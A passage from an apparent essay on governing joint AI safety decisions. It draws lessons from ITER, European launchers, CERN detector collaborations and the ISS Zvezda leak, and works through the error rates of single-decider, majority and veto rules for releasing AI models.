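The third issue shows that ITER and the regulator knew about the misshapen edges by January 2022. The hold covered only welding, and in May ITER lowered the first sector, with its thermal shield and magnets, into the assembly pit, where it planned to correct the edges. In June the Council praised the project's "steady progress". The public learned of the defects in November from Pietro Barabaschi, who had become Director-General in September after Bigot's death. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* explains that by then a repair in the pit was pointless, because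 the damaged thermal shield meant ITER had to take the whole module apart. ITER lifted the module out in 2023.

ITER obeyed the hold, which is the closest example in its record of an order that bound all seven members. The order rested on French law, not on the Director-General's authority. Obeying it also caused little disruption at first. ITER said in February 2022 that the hold had not affected its schedule because the second sector was months from being ready. The defects would later have stopped the welding anyway. According to ASN's report for 2022, the regulator still lacked enough information to take a position on lifting the hold and asked for a completely new file.

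ITER did less well at reporting its faults. More than a year passed between when the problems were first detected and the repair plan of January 2023, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements* (2023). The domestic agencies may have known much earlier than the public, though Barabaschi insisted that there was no scandal. Claessens (2022), a critic of the project, alleged serious mismanagement and environmental risks in March 2022, eight months before ITER announced the defects.

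### The schedule of 2024 and the Council's verdicts

Barabaschi reorganised the project, renegotiated major contracts and put more effort into quality control. In June 2024 he proposed a new schedule, Baseline 2024. Research would begin in 2034, and the reactor would reach full magnetic energy in 2036. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel meant to produce large amounts of power, would begin in 2039, four years later than in the 2016 plan. The nine-year gap between the old date for first plasma and the new start of research overstates the delay, because the first phase will now use a much more complete machine and include much more science. Sözcü reported an extra cost of about €5 billion.

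Assembly resumed in September 2024. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi (2025)) reports that ITER did 30 per cent more work in 2024 than in any previous year. In November 2025 the Council noted that the project was slightly ahead of the new schedule and spending less than planned (ITER (2025)). In April 2026 the regulator agreed to take the vacuum vessel out of pressure-equipment rules that derive from a different kind of reactor. ITER had asked for this openly and waited for the answer, much as a partner should when it wants a waiver. In June the Council praised ITER's "execution discipline" and its exchanges with the regulator (ITER (2026)). On 28 July 2026 ITER lowered the sixth of nine modules into the pit, nearly half a year early, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

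The modules in the pit are better evidence than the Council's praise. The Council is responsible for the project it is assessing, and it issued its June 2022 statement months after managers had learned of the defects. The favourable indices also measure progress against a schedule that already allowed for the repairs. The project also seemed to be on track two years into the 2016 schedule, so the real test will come when workers weld the sectors together.

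### Authority, novelty and the pandemic

The causes of ITER's delays overlapped, so any estimate of how many years each one added would be guesswork. The European Commission named immature and changing designs as a key reason for the delays before 2015, and attributed the design problems to the complexity and novelty of the parts. Nobody had built a reactor like this, so the designs would have had to change even if one person had held full authority over ITER. Weak authority mostly affected how long each change took, how many people could reopen it and who paid for it. Bigot settled the building design quickly, which suggests that the delays from weak authority were large.

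The pandemic is a reasonable partial explanation for the loss of the 2025 date, and ASN was still waiting in 2021 for a schedule that took account of it. But the pandemic doesn't explain the chlorine in the cooling pipes. The plan also had no spare time, so almost any setback would have made it fail, and the members had chosen it with a strong Director-General in place.

The reactor's novelty explains the cracks better than it explains the faulty edges. The cracks came from an unusual combination of materials and processes, and a manufacturer might easily not have foreseen them. Welding a huge double-walled steel chamber without distorting it is also difficult, but measuring the finished edges is ordinary engineering. ITER knew the edges were wrong before it lowered the first sector into the pit, so novelty can't explain the decision to install the sector.

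Bigot's authority may have done little to stop such parts because it mainly covered decisions between partners, while the defects arose in factories, under contracts between a domestic agency and its supplier. As Director-General, he could order the agencies to agree on a design, but he depended on them and on his own inspectors to learn whether a part matched it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had gained formal authority but not necessarily the information he needed for real authority.

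Even with that information, refusing a sector would have been hard. No other supplier had a spare, and sending the sector back would have delayed all later work. A plan to correct the edges on site must have appealed to managers who were already late. They also lacked the separation between schedule and safety that the Columbia board had recommended for NASA, because the Director-General was responsible for the schedule and, as nuclear operator, for safety. Only the regulator had no schedule to protect, and its hold covered the weld but not the decision to lower the sector.

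Barabaschi's response fits this explanation, since his publicly reported reforms concern quality control, reporting and lines of responsibility more than the right to give orders. In 2023 ITER surveyed its staff on quality and interviewed experts from NASA and from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to its annual report. An AI project in which one partner contributes the data centre or the test environment would face a similar difficulty. Its central authority would need the right to inspect that partner's work while it was under way, and enough time in the schedule to reject it.

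ITER therefore gives only limited support to Premise 4. The members accepted a stronger central authority after years of expensive problems, took part in its board and kept delivering their parts. They did so when decisions were in their interest, when a fund covered the cost or when French law required it. The published record contains no clear case of a domestic agency idling its factory at its own expense because the Director-General told it to.

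### A rocket built in national stages

European governments had tried a similar division of work with an even weaker central authority. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) began work in 1964 on a satellite launcher called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy worked on the test satellites, Belgium and the Netherlands on guidance and radio equipment, and Australia provided the first launch site. Each government placed the contracts for its part with its own companies. ELDO's secretariat in Paris could coordinate the work but had little control over the contracts, so nobody had effective authority over the whole rocket.

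The early flights went fairly well. They mainly tested the first stage, which Britain had already developed as a missile. Failures began when the stages had to work together. In August 1967 the second stage failed to ignite, and in December it failed to separate from the first. All four of Europa's attempts to put a satellite into orbit, between 1968 and 1971, also failed. The third stage failed on the first two attempts. On the third attempt all the stages fired, but the protective cover over the satellite stayed on, which made the rocket too heavy to reach orbit. On the last, the guidance system failed and the rocket broke up.

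Some of these failures occurred at interfaces, such as the one between a British stage and a French one, and a stronger secretariat might have caught them by testing the complete rocket more. But new rockets with a single owner often failed in that period too. ELDO also had unreliable political support. Britain announced in 1968 that it would pay nothing beyond its existing commitments, and a secretariat with better engineers could not have prevented that.

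The governments cancelled Europa in 1973. Two years later they signed the convention for the European Space Agency, which replaced ELDO and a separate organisation for space research. Its launcher, Ariane, had a single manager, the French space agency CNES. France paid more than 60 per cent of the development cost and took on most of the risk of overspending. The other countries paid into a common programme, and their companies received work roughly in proportion. Those countries still got jobs and experience, as ITER's members do, but the contracts now went through CNES.

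Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979. Two of its next four launches failed, so having a single manager did not prevent failures. But CNES was responsible for finding the faults, and it controlled the contracts needed to get them fixed.

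## Projects that stay disciplined by agreement

Europe's launcher became more reliable after one agency took control of the contracts, but some large projects have worked well without giving anyone that control. At CERN, institutes from dozens of countries supply parts of the detectors and run the detectors together, and no institute can give another orders. This is the strongest evidence for the rival claim that partners can stay disciplined by agreement.

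### How ATLAS and CMS share the work

ATLAS and CMS are two detectors on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, an underground ring in which beams of particles collide. CERN pays for the collider from its own budget. The participating institutes pay for the detectors, mostly by building parts, and may add cash for shared infrastructure (Wells 2024, *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments*). CMS had 201 institutes in 43 countries in July 2015, and more than 6,000 scientists, engineers and students now work on it (naturalsciences.ch, *Florencia Canelli appointed CMS Deputy Spokesperson*).

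Each institute or its funding agency signs a memorandum of understanding with CERN about what it will build and help to run. These documents depend largely on goodwill. A clause in CERN's *MoU for M&O* (2002), which covers the maintenance and operation of CMS, makes such memoranda "not legally binding".

A collaboration board of institute representatives makes major decisions. Every institute in ATLAS has one vote, according to ATLAS's *Collaboration membership*. Under the CMS constitution (CMS, 2015), an institute has its own representative only if at least three of its physicists pay towards running costs, and smaller institutes from the same country can share one. The board elects a spokesperson to lead the experiment for two years. CMS doesn't allow re-election, while ATLAS's *The Collaboration* mentions a possible second term.

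A technical coordinator makes sure the parts fit together and people can work on them safely. In CMS, the coordinator must be a CERN employee, at least temporarily, and needs approval from both CERN and the collaboration board. The coordinator therefore answers to both the laboratory and the institutes.

Much of this structure developed while the work was under way. According to a CERN timeline for one of the detectors, elected management teams took over coordination after 1992, but the partners did not define their reporting lines until a 1998 memorandum.

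### From a proposal to a decision

The collider's planners first had to choose which detectors to build. Four groups proposed general-purpose detectors. Two merged in 1992 to form ATLAS, and another became CMS. At CERN, independent experts review such proposals, and a Research Board chaired by the laboratory's Director-General approves or rejects them. The institutes could agree among themselves on a design, but they needed CERN's permission to build it.

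Choices within a detector depend more on the institutes. Suppose the group building a new CMS tracker, the detector's innermost part, which records the paths of particles, wants a better cooling system. The system's thicker pipes would take up space that the neighbouring group needs for cables. Under the CMS constitution, the proposal would go through the following steps.

1. The tracker group works out the design. Before it starts major construction or spending, the technical coordinator organises an engineering review with the agreement of the tracker's manager.
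2. The reviewers check the design, its safety and its interfaces with the neighbouring parts. They send a written report to the tracker's manager, with copies to the spokesperson and the management board.
3. If the neighbouring group still objects, the management board, which includes managers from both groups, tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the spokesperson proposes a compromise, such as a longer route for the pipes.
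4. If somebody rejects the compromise, the spokesperson decides, but the collaboration board has to approve the decision.
5. If the collaboration board can't agree either, it sets a date for a decision and circulates the arguments in writing. It then votes if necessary, and the option with the most votes usually wins.

No single institute can block the change, which is an important difference from the ITER Council. The spokesperson can't force it through either, since the institutes have the final vote. The constitution also requires at least one review of each detector system during manufacturing. The coordinator decides which production processes to review, so reviewers can find problems while a part is still in the factory.

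The institutes that lose the vote may still be reluctant to rebuild their cable supports. According to *Governance of LHC collaborations* (Wells, 2022), when a part runs into technical difficulty, an internal review looks for the cause and a review committee exposes the problem. The spokesperson "negotiates new solutions" and reports to a board on which the funding agencies oversee their money. An institute that did nothing would therefore have to explain itself to the agencies that fund its research.

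An institute that withdrew its staff and money from CMS could also lose its seat on the board and its researchers' place on the papers. The collaboration publishes its results under its own name and ties voting rights and authorship to each institute's contributions. Peer pressure at CMS therefore has some force, because the members control board seats and authorship, which each of them wants.

### Where CERN can give orders

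The CMS institutes leave safety to a safety officer rather than negotiating over it. The officer has "full authority over personnel and equipment" in all matters concerning the experiment's safety, whichever institute employs the people or owns the equipment. The officer also appoints and trains people to oversee safety during shifts. If a university's power supply overheats in the CMS cavern, the officer can have it switched off without asking the university.

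This authority comes from CERN's safety rules, under which the technical coordinator holds overall responsibility for safety and delegates executive authority to the officer. But the institutes take part in the appointment, because the management and collaboration boards have to confirm it. The officer's orders are probably easier for the institutes to follow because they have approved the person giving them.

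CERN also has power because it controls access to the site and runs the collider. Its General Conditions, which set the rules for users, are legally binding, even though the memoranda on running costs are not. Even a perfect component built at a partner institute is of little use until CERN lets it into the cavern and sends beams through the machine. CERN therefore controls something its partners can't proceed without, which is the condition from the Microsoft–OpenAI case.

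ATLAS and CMS therefore only partly support the rival claim. They show that hundreds of independent institutes can agree on designs, check one another's interfaces and build detectors that work. The two experiments announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. But each experiment also has what amounts to a central technical authority for safety on site. The published rules don't show how often the safety officers stop work or how quickly people obey, so the evidence of discipline comes more from the detectors' success than from records of holds and waivers.

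The CMS technical coordinator's role is also hard to reconcile with premise 3, because the coordinator is both responsible for safety and in charge of installation and upgrades, which have schedules to meet. The Columbia board wanted NASA to separate such duties. CERN's safety unit provides some independence by helping to choose the safety officer, but the officer's authority still comes through the coordinator.

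### The space station's consensus rule

The International Space Station has far fewer partners than CMS, and none of them owns the whole station. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and members of the European Space Agency signed the *Space Station Agreement* (1998). The *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), between NASA and the Russian agency now called Roscosmos, sets out how the two agencies should make decisions.

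The agencies jointly sign interface documents that control how their parts connect. NASA leads the work on overall safety requirements, and each partner writes its own detailed requirements, which must be at least as strict. Roscosmos certifies that the Russian segment is safe, while NASA certifies the station as a whole. Both agencies must therefore judge the same Russian module and could reach different conclusions.

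The agreement handles disagreements in several ways, depending on the subject and on how urgent it is.

- **Design and assembly:** NASA chairs a control board and should try to reach consensus. A partner can appeal against the chair's decision to a committee that NASA and Roscosmos lead together. Until they settle the appeal, Roscosmos need not carry out the decision on its own modules.
- **Running the station:** A coordination board of all the partners should decide by consensus. If it can't do so in time, its NASA chair may decide. A partner that disputes the decision can ask for formal consultations, and in the meantime it may refuse to act on its own modules.
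- **Political questions:** If an issue isn't mainly technical or programmatic, the chair has no tie-break, and the partners have to use the consultation procedure.
- **Emergencies:** The partners prepare procedures in advance. If these don't cover an emergency and there is no time for consensus, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and its crew.

NASA's ordinary tie-break lets it end a discussion and go ahead with its own modules, but Roscosmos can keep a Russian module as it is while it contests the decision. Only NASA's emergency power comes close to binding Roscosmos, and the agreement requires NASA to follow procedures the partners approved beforehand when using it.

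If a partner in the International Space Station fails to do its share of running it, the others meet to discuss what to do, and they might reduce that partner's right to use the station. Under the agreement, Roscosmos supplies propellant and raises the station's orbit, while NASA adds to the Russian segment's electricity, so each would find it hard to punish the other without endangering its own crew.

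### Seven years of leaks

A long-running air leak has tested the rules in Zvezda, a Russian module with a small transfer tunnel between its main section and a docking port. The station's partners found the leak in September 2019, according to The Insider's *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»* (2026). The crew found a crack in the tunnel in October 2020 and sealed it the following March, and by the end of 2021 they had found at least six cracks. Roscosmos had at first suspected that the leak was in the American segment, according to Gazeta.ru's *На МКС произошла утечка* (2026).

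The repairs reduced the leak but didn't end it. Antena 3's *Rusia nu a reușit nici după 7 ani să repare scurgerea*, which relays a Gizmodo report, puts the leak at about 0.45 kilograms of air a day before it doubled in early 2024. It peaked at about 1.7 kilograms a day that April, and NASA raised the risk to its highest rating. In June 2025 Roscosmos said it had stopped the leak completely, but a month later its deputy head said longer observation had shown that it hadn't. NASA found the tunnel stable in January 2026, but the leak returned in May.

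The two agencies disagreed openly on 5 June 2026. Roscosmos had decided on a more extensive repair, and NASA ordered five of the seven people on board into a docked SpaceX Dragon capsule in case they had to leave. NASA said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" (Wall, 2026, *Astronauts on International Space Station take shelter in SpaceX Dragon*). The five included a Russian cosmonaut from the capsule's crew. His two Russian colleagues stayed out of the capsule to work on the leak.

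Roscosmos maintained that the crew was in no danger. However, it reportedly planned to saw through a bracket to reach a suspected leak, and NASA officials feared this could weaken the surrounding structure. Roscosmos paused the structural repair to study more measurements, and NASA sent the five back to work, as Dnews's *Συναγερμός στον Διεθνή Διαστημικό Σταθμό* reports. The alarm had lasted about an hour.

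None of these accounts mentions NASA using its tie-break or its emergency power over the repair. NASA moved people to safety and said publicly that it was doing so, which needed less agreement. This may have pressured Roscosmos to stop, but the new measurements may have been enough on their own. The episode shows that a partner can pause risky work during a dispute, but it doesn't prove that Roscosmos obeyed a hold.

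Two weeks later, the agencies still disagreed about the tunnel's future, according to The News International's *International Space Station leak crisis* (2026). In October, the Russian space analyst Georgy Trishkin, citing his own sources, wrote that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into closing it. Cargo ships would still dock there to adjust the station's orbit, but the crew would keep the hatch shut. Zak's *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda* also reported a permanent closure. Roscosmos's head, Dmitry Bakanov, denied this on 29 October, saying the compartment was working normally while repairs continued, according to Kommersant's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026).

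The next cargo flight fits the reports of a closure better than Roscosmos's denial. Progress MS-36 took off on 24 November and docked at another Russian module, Rassvet, which usually receives crewed ships. Zvezda should have been next in the rotation, according to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. The change of port doesn't prove that the hatch will stay shut, and Roscosmos has not withdrawn its denial. As of late November 2026, the leak has no confirmed permanent repair, and neither agency seems to have announced an agreed solution.

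Agreement has a mixed record here. The agencies have monitored the leak together for years despite very poor relations between their governments, and reportedly nobody on the station has been harmed by it. Roscosmos also corrected its own claim that the leak had stopped. But the partners have lived with a known fault for seven years and have disagreed about its cause and severity. With a stronger tie-break, they might have closed the hatch sooner, but they still would not have known why the metal was cracking. Earlier closure would also have kept Roscosmos from using the tunnel to unload cargo.

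### Three ways to govern a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) offers a way to compare the cases. It describes three basic forms that a network of legally separate organisations with a common goal can take. The members can govern it together, one member can lead it, or they can set up a separate administrative body to run it.

Provan and Kenis argue that the best form depends on the four conditions in the table. "Need for coordination" stands for what they call the need for network-level competencies, meaning the skills and effort the network as a whole requires. This need rises when members depend heavily on one another's work.

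| Condition | Members govern together | One member leads | Separate administrative body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Trust | Widespread among members | Mostly between each member and the leader | Moderately widespread |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
| Need for coordination | Low | Moderate | High |

The number of members matters because shared government requires every member to deal with every other. Five partners form 10 pairs, and the 201 institutes in CMS formed 20,100. Trust matters because members who don't trust one another will want somebody to check what the others are doing. A single leader, by contrast, can hold together members with rather different goals, as long as each has enough reason to work with the leader.

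CMS has many members and a great need for coordination, so on this theory it should not govern itself through meetings of equals alone, and it does not. The collaboration board keeps the final say, but elected managers and a technical coordination team do most of the work that, under the theory, a separate body would do. CERN leads on safety and access. The institutes also agree closely on their goal. Wells attributes the success of CERN's experiments to fair sharing, a joint physics goal and "the determination to succeed". This account may be a little generous because it comes from CERN, but joint publication does give the institutes a reason to help one another.

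The space station has few members, which favours shared government, but its modules depend on one another for power, propulsion and air, and trust between NASA and Roscosmos is limited. In November 2026, less than 16 hours before take-off, NASA declined to confirm the launch time of Progress MS-36, which Entrevue's *International Space Station* took as a sign of worsening relations. Under the theory, this interdependence and limited trust would favour a leader. NASA formally has that role but has little authority over the Russian segment. This helps to explain why the partners can run the station from day to day but take years to settle a dispute inside one partner's module.

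Their goals also overlap only partly. Both agencies want the station to keep working and the crew to survive, but Roscosmos would lose a docking port if the tunnel were closed, and Russian officials have differed on how long they will need it. In March 2026 Bakanov expected the partners to sink the station in 2030. A month later the head of the company that built Zvezda's hull said that Russia and the United States would extend the module's life to 2032. The longer Roscosmos expects to need the tunnel, the more reason it has to repair it rather than close it.

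These explanations fit fairly easily because both outcomes are already known. Provan and Kenis offer propositions for others to test, and two cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most. Their conditions also leave out who is harmed when something goes wrong. Partners have an obvious reason to cooperate on safety when they share the danger, as they do in both cases. A mistake in the CMS cavern would mainly hurt the collaboration's own people and equipment, and both space agencies have crew aboard the station.

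### What rival AI developers have in common

Provan and Kenis did not study AI companies, so what follows is inferred from the companies' public behaviour. Rival developers are clearly few enough to meet the condition on numbers. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has three founders, and ten companies endorsed the Paris call. Groups of that size could govern themselves without a large staff.

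They probably don't meet the condition on trust. They compete for customers and keep their methods secret, and a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI put some of their private dealings before a court. When Irregular's test environments failed, its customers announced their incidents separately. Trust may grow if they share more information, but for now they seem to trust each other too little to govern anything costly together.

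AI developers agree only partly on goals. They all want to avoid a disaster that would hurt people or bring harsh regulation, but each also wants to release its model before the others. ATLAS and CMS are rivals too, but they accept the same safety rules because both need CERN's collider. No single host controls a site that every AI developer must use. Irregular came closest to being such a host for one kind of test, but each developer could take its work elsewhere. AI developers also bear less of the damage, since the victims of the 2026 test incidents were mostly outsiders.

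How much coordination developers need depends on what they want to do together. They could plausibly agree on a common format for incident reports and keep to it without a leader, because this takes little coordination. Stopping several companies' tests on the same day takes a great deal, because somebody has to receive the warning, judge it and reach every company quickly. By Provan and Kenis's reasoning, that task would require a leading member or a separate body. The developers would find a separate body easier to accept, since few would want to take a stop order from a competitor.

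## One decider, a majority or a veto for each partner: comparing the errors

Premise 5 is that a central body's errors and delays do less harm than those of partners who decide together. No shared AI project seems to have published a count of its wrong approvals and wrong stops, so the comparison has to start with arithmetic.

The partners can err by releasing a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one. A stricter rule makes dangerous releases rarer but blocks more safe models, so it makes little sense to judge a rule by only one type of error.

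### Five partners, four rules

Suppose five partners each judge a finished model independently. Each passes a dangerous model with probability 0.10 and rejects a safe one with probability 0.20. These are invented figures for partners who are fairly competent and a little cautious. The probability of each error for the whole project depends on whether it uses a single decider, a majority vote or a veto for each partner.

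- Any partner may release alone. A dangerous model gets out unless all five reject it, so the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The partners block a safe model only if all five reject it, with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.
- All five must agree. A dangerous model now needs five wrong approvals, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. But a safe model needs five correct ones, so the partners block it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.
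- The majority decides. A dangerous model needs at least three wrong approvals. Three of the five partners can be wrong in ten ways and four in five ways, so the chance is 10(0.1³)(0.9²) + 5(0.1⁴)(0.9) + 0.1⁵, or 0.86 per cent. The same sum with 0.2 and 0.8 gives 5.8 per cent for blocking a safe model.
- One decider, no better than a single partner, makes the two errors 10 and 20 per cent of the time.

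The majority makes both errors less often than the single decider. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, by which a majority of independent judges, each right more often than not, becomes more reliable as the group grows.

### How vetoes and solo releases bias a group

Economists have studied the two extreme rules as ways to organise an economy. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the American Economic Review in 1986) compares hierarchies with polyarchies. In a hierarchy, one office forwards the projects it likes to a second office, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a polyarchy, two firms judge projects separately and either can go ahead alone. If each office or firm accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p).

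A "hierarchy" in this sense is more like a consensus rule than a single boss, because a refusal at any level is final. The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The two differ only when the verdict is split, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so the choice between them depends on whether projects with one yes and one no are worth doing on average. If two partners from the example judged equal numbers of safe and dangerous models, and both errors were equally bad, these projects would be worth doing, because the partners reject safe models more often than they pass dangerous ones. But few people would consider rejecting a safe AI model as bad as passing a dangerous one.

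Sah and Stiglitz also let the judges adjust their standards. Firms in the polyarchy become stricter than offices in the hierarchy, because nobody will recheck what they accept and other firms have already rejected some of the projects they see. Assuming fixed error rates may therefore exaggerate the gap between the rules. A partner with a veto may be more lenient if it knows that four other partners also have a veto.

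Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that letting anyone act alone is risky even when everybody wants the common good. The most optimistic member decides for the group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is much too optimistic. In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. If the action does one unit of harm, the chance that somebody takes it passes 50 per cent with four agents. The model leaves out what competing AI companies gain from releasing early, so the example's 41 per cent may be too low for them.

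The same problem arises in reverse when any member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and his co-authors cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. ITER's Council had the same weakness because each member could block a decision.

Agents can reduce the unilateralist's curse without any authority by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In the model with four agents, each should act only if it estimates a benefit of at least one unit. This requires each agent to know roughly how many others could act and to accept that it may be the most optimistic of them. A majority vote comes close to the best possible result. Even giving the decision to one person chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, removes the bias towards action, though that person's own errors remain.

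The main objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that the principle they propose might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, uses this concession to argue that acting alone usually helps. That argument is a stronger reason to protect a partner that reports a fault without permission than to let one partner release a model that the other four consider dangerous, since that partner can usually release the model later if it turns out to have been right.

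### How accurate a central authority must be

To match the majority on both errors, a central authority would have to pass at most 0.86 per cent of dangerous models and reject at most 5.8 per cent of safe ones. A single partner makes the first error about 12 times as often and the second about three and a half times as often. Being stricter wouldn't be enough, because an authority with the same information would then reject more safe models.

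The authority could do better by getting more information. A vote records only yes or no, not how sure each partner was. Suppose that each judgement comes from a danger score with normally distributed errors, and that the authority can average the scores from several independent tests. With three tests, it would do slightly worse than the majority of five. With four, it could pass the same 0.86 per cent of dangerous models as the majority and block only about 3 per cent of safe ones. An authority that sees the partners' raw results can therefore do better than their vote, even if its judgement is no better than theirs.

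This condition is hard to meet because partners may not want to share raw results with a body that can stop their release. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that people never communicate everything they know, and in their hierarchy each office passes on only a verdict. A central authority that received five one-line summaries would be no better informed than a voting committee.

A committee whose majority vote binds all five partners also counts as a central technical authority. The arithmetic so far is therefore a reason to prefer a voting body to a single head, but it is little help in deciding whether partners should have a central authority at all.

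### When partners make the same mistake

The majority does well because the partners make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all five share one judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time. When they share a judgement, every rule gives the same result as one partner deciding alone. The majority's chance of releasing a dangerous model is then half of 10 per cent plus half of 0.86 per cent, or about 5.4 per cent. The same calculation gives about 12.9 per cent for blocking a safe one.

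| Rule | Dangerous model released, independent partners | Safe model blocked, independent partners | Dangerous model released, judgement shared half the time | Safe model blocked, judgement shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any partner may release | 41% | 0.03% | 25% | 10% |
| Majority | 0.86% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 12.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 26% | 5.0% | 23% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 67% | 5.0% | 44% |
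| Single decider | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The veto's results worsen most when the partners are not independent. With independent partners it almost never released a dangerous model, but now it does so 5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the majority. It still blocks more than three times as many safe models as the majority does. The single decider's errors don't change, so a central authority now has to be only about twice as good as one partner at catching dangerous models to match the majority vote.

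Partners in an AI project may make the same errors for several reasons. They may run the same public benchmarks or rely on the developer's description of its own model. They may also buy tests from the same supplier, as four developers did from Irregular. If a test can't detect a danger, five partners who rely on that test will all miss it. Partners may also use similar AI models to read transcripts and grade results, and researchers have measured how often such models make the same mistakes.

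Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so more accurate graders may not be more independent.

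Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel loses this way. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. In the example with five partners, sharing a judgement half the time gives a correlation of 0.5 and 1.7 effective votes.

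Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent. The same problem affects the five partners, whose unanimous approval is about 33,000 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one if they are independent, but only 11 times as likely if they share a judgement half the time.

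*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent votes. These studies tested models on questions with known answers, so they don't measure the correlation between companies' errors in judging a release, which could be lower if human reviewers disagree about the evidence. Even so, the studies make independence a poor default assumption wherever AI models do much of the checking.

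Correlated errors also strengthen the case for one very good decider. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right 84.2 per cent of the time and the panel 77.7 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models, whose majority vote scored 84.3 per cent against 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but majority voting didn't always select the right answer. It is hard for a safety authority to find out who the best judge is. The researchers identified theirs by checking the answers, whereas partners may go years without learning whether they approved a dangerous model, let alone whether they blocked a safe one.

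### Weighing a dangerous release against a blocked model

The best rule depends on how much worse one error is than the other and on how common dangerous models are. Suppose the five partners review 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous.

If the partners judge independently and any of them may release a model alone, about 20 dangerous models are released. A majority vote reduces this to about 0.4 on average but blocks 55 more safe models. The vote is therefore better if releasing a dangerous model is at least three times as bad as blocking a safe one, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

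Moving from a majority to a veto for each partner is much harder to justify. It prevents another 0.4 dangerous releases on average but blocks about 580 more safe models. For the veto to be worthwhile, a dangerous release would have to be about 1,400 times as bad as a wrongly blocked model. That seems plausible for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, but not for one that would produce embarrassing answers.

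Requiring four approvals is often a better compromise. It beats a simple majority once a dangerous release is about 480 times as bad as a blocked model, and full agreement beats it only when that ratio exceeds about 17,000. Economists have reached similar conclusions in more general models. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) choose the required level of consensus by weighing the losses from each type of error and the cost of evaluation. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies usually waste some of the judges' information.

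With shared judgements, a majority vote releases about 2.7 of the 50 dangerous models. If a dangerous release is more than about 300 times as bad as a blocked safe model, the partners would do better to refuse all 1,000 models than to rely on a majority vote. Below that ratio the majority is the best of the rules, so on these figures a veto for each partner is never the best choice. Spending money on a different kind of test would help more than adding another vote.

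There is also a third option besides releasing or blocking a model, which is to release it to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can do this while attackers have only the previous generation. Across the releases it examined, this was the best option in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations. The share was highest for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which brought the largest jump in offensive ability. The result assumes that attackers do not get the early version. If that is realistic, an authority that can approve a limited release avoids much of the harm from either error.

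### Partners who ignore the vote, and other omissions

The figures for majority voting assume that the losing side complies. If one of the five partners ignores the vote and releases whatever it considers safe, the chance of a dangerous release rises from 0.86 to 10.3 per cent, slightly higher than with a single decider whom everybody obeys. With two such partners it is 19 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group might exclude a member who wants to vote but won't accept the result, though exclusion doesn't stop a member that has its own copy of the model from releasing it.

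A single decider is easier to capture, which means getting it to approve whatever an interested party wants. Suppose any decider is captured 5 per cent of the time. One decider would then release 14.5 per cent of dangerous models, while a majority of five, each captured independently, would release about 2.4 per cent. But the partners may all want the revenue from a release, and commercial pressure would then affect several votes at once. An outside authority with its own budget might resist that pressure better than five companies, for the reasons the Columbia board gave in NASA's case.

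A project also depends more on the decider's quality when there is only one. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people control appointments. A project with an excellent safety chief may therefore do very well until that person leaves.

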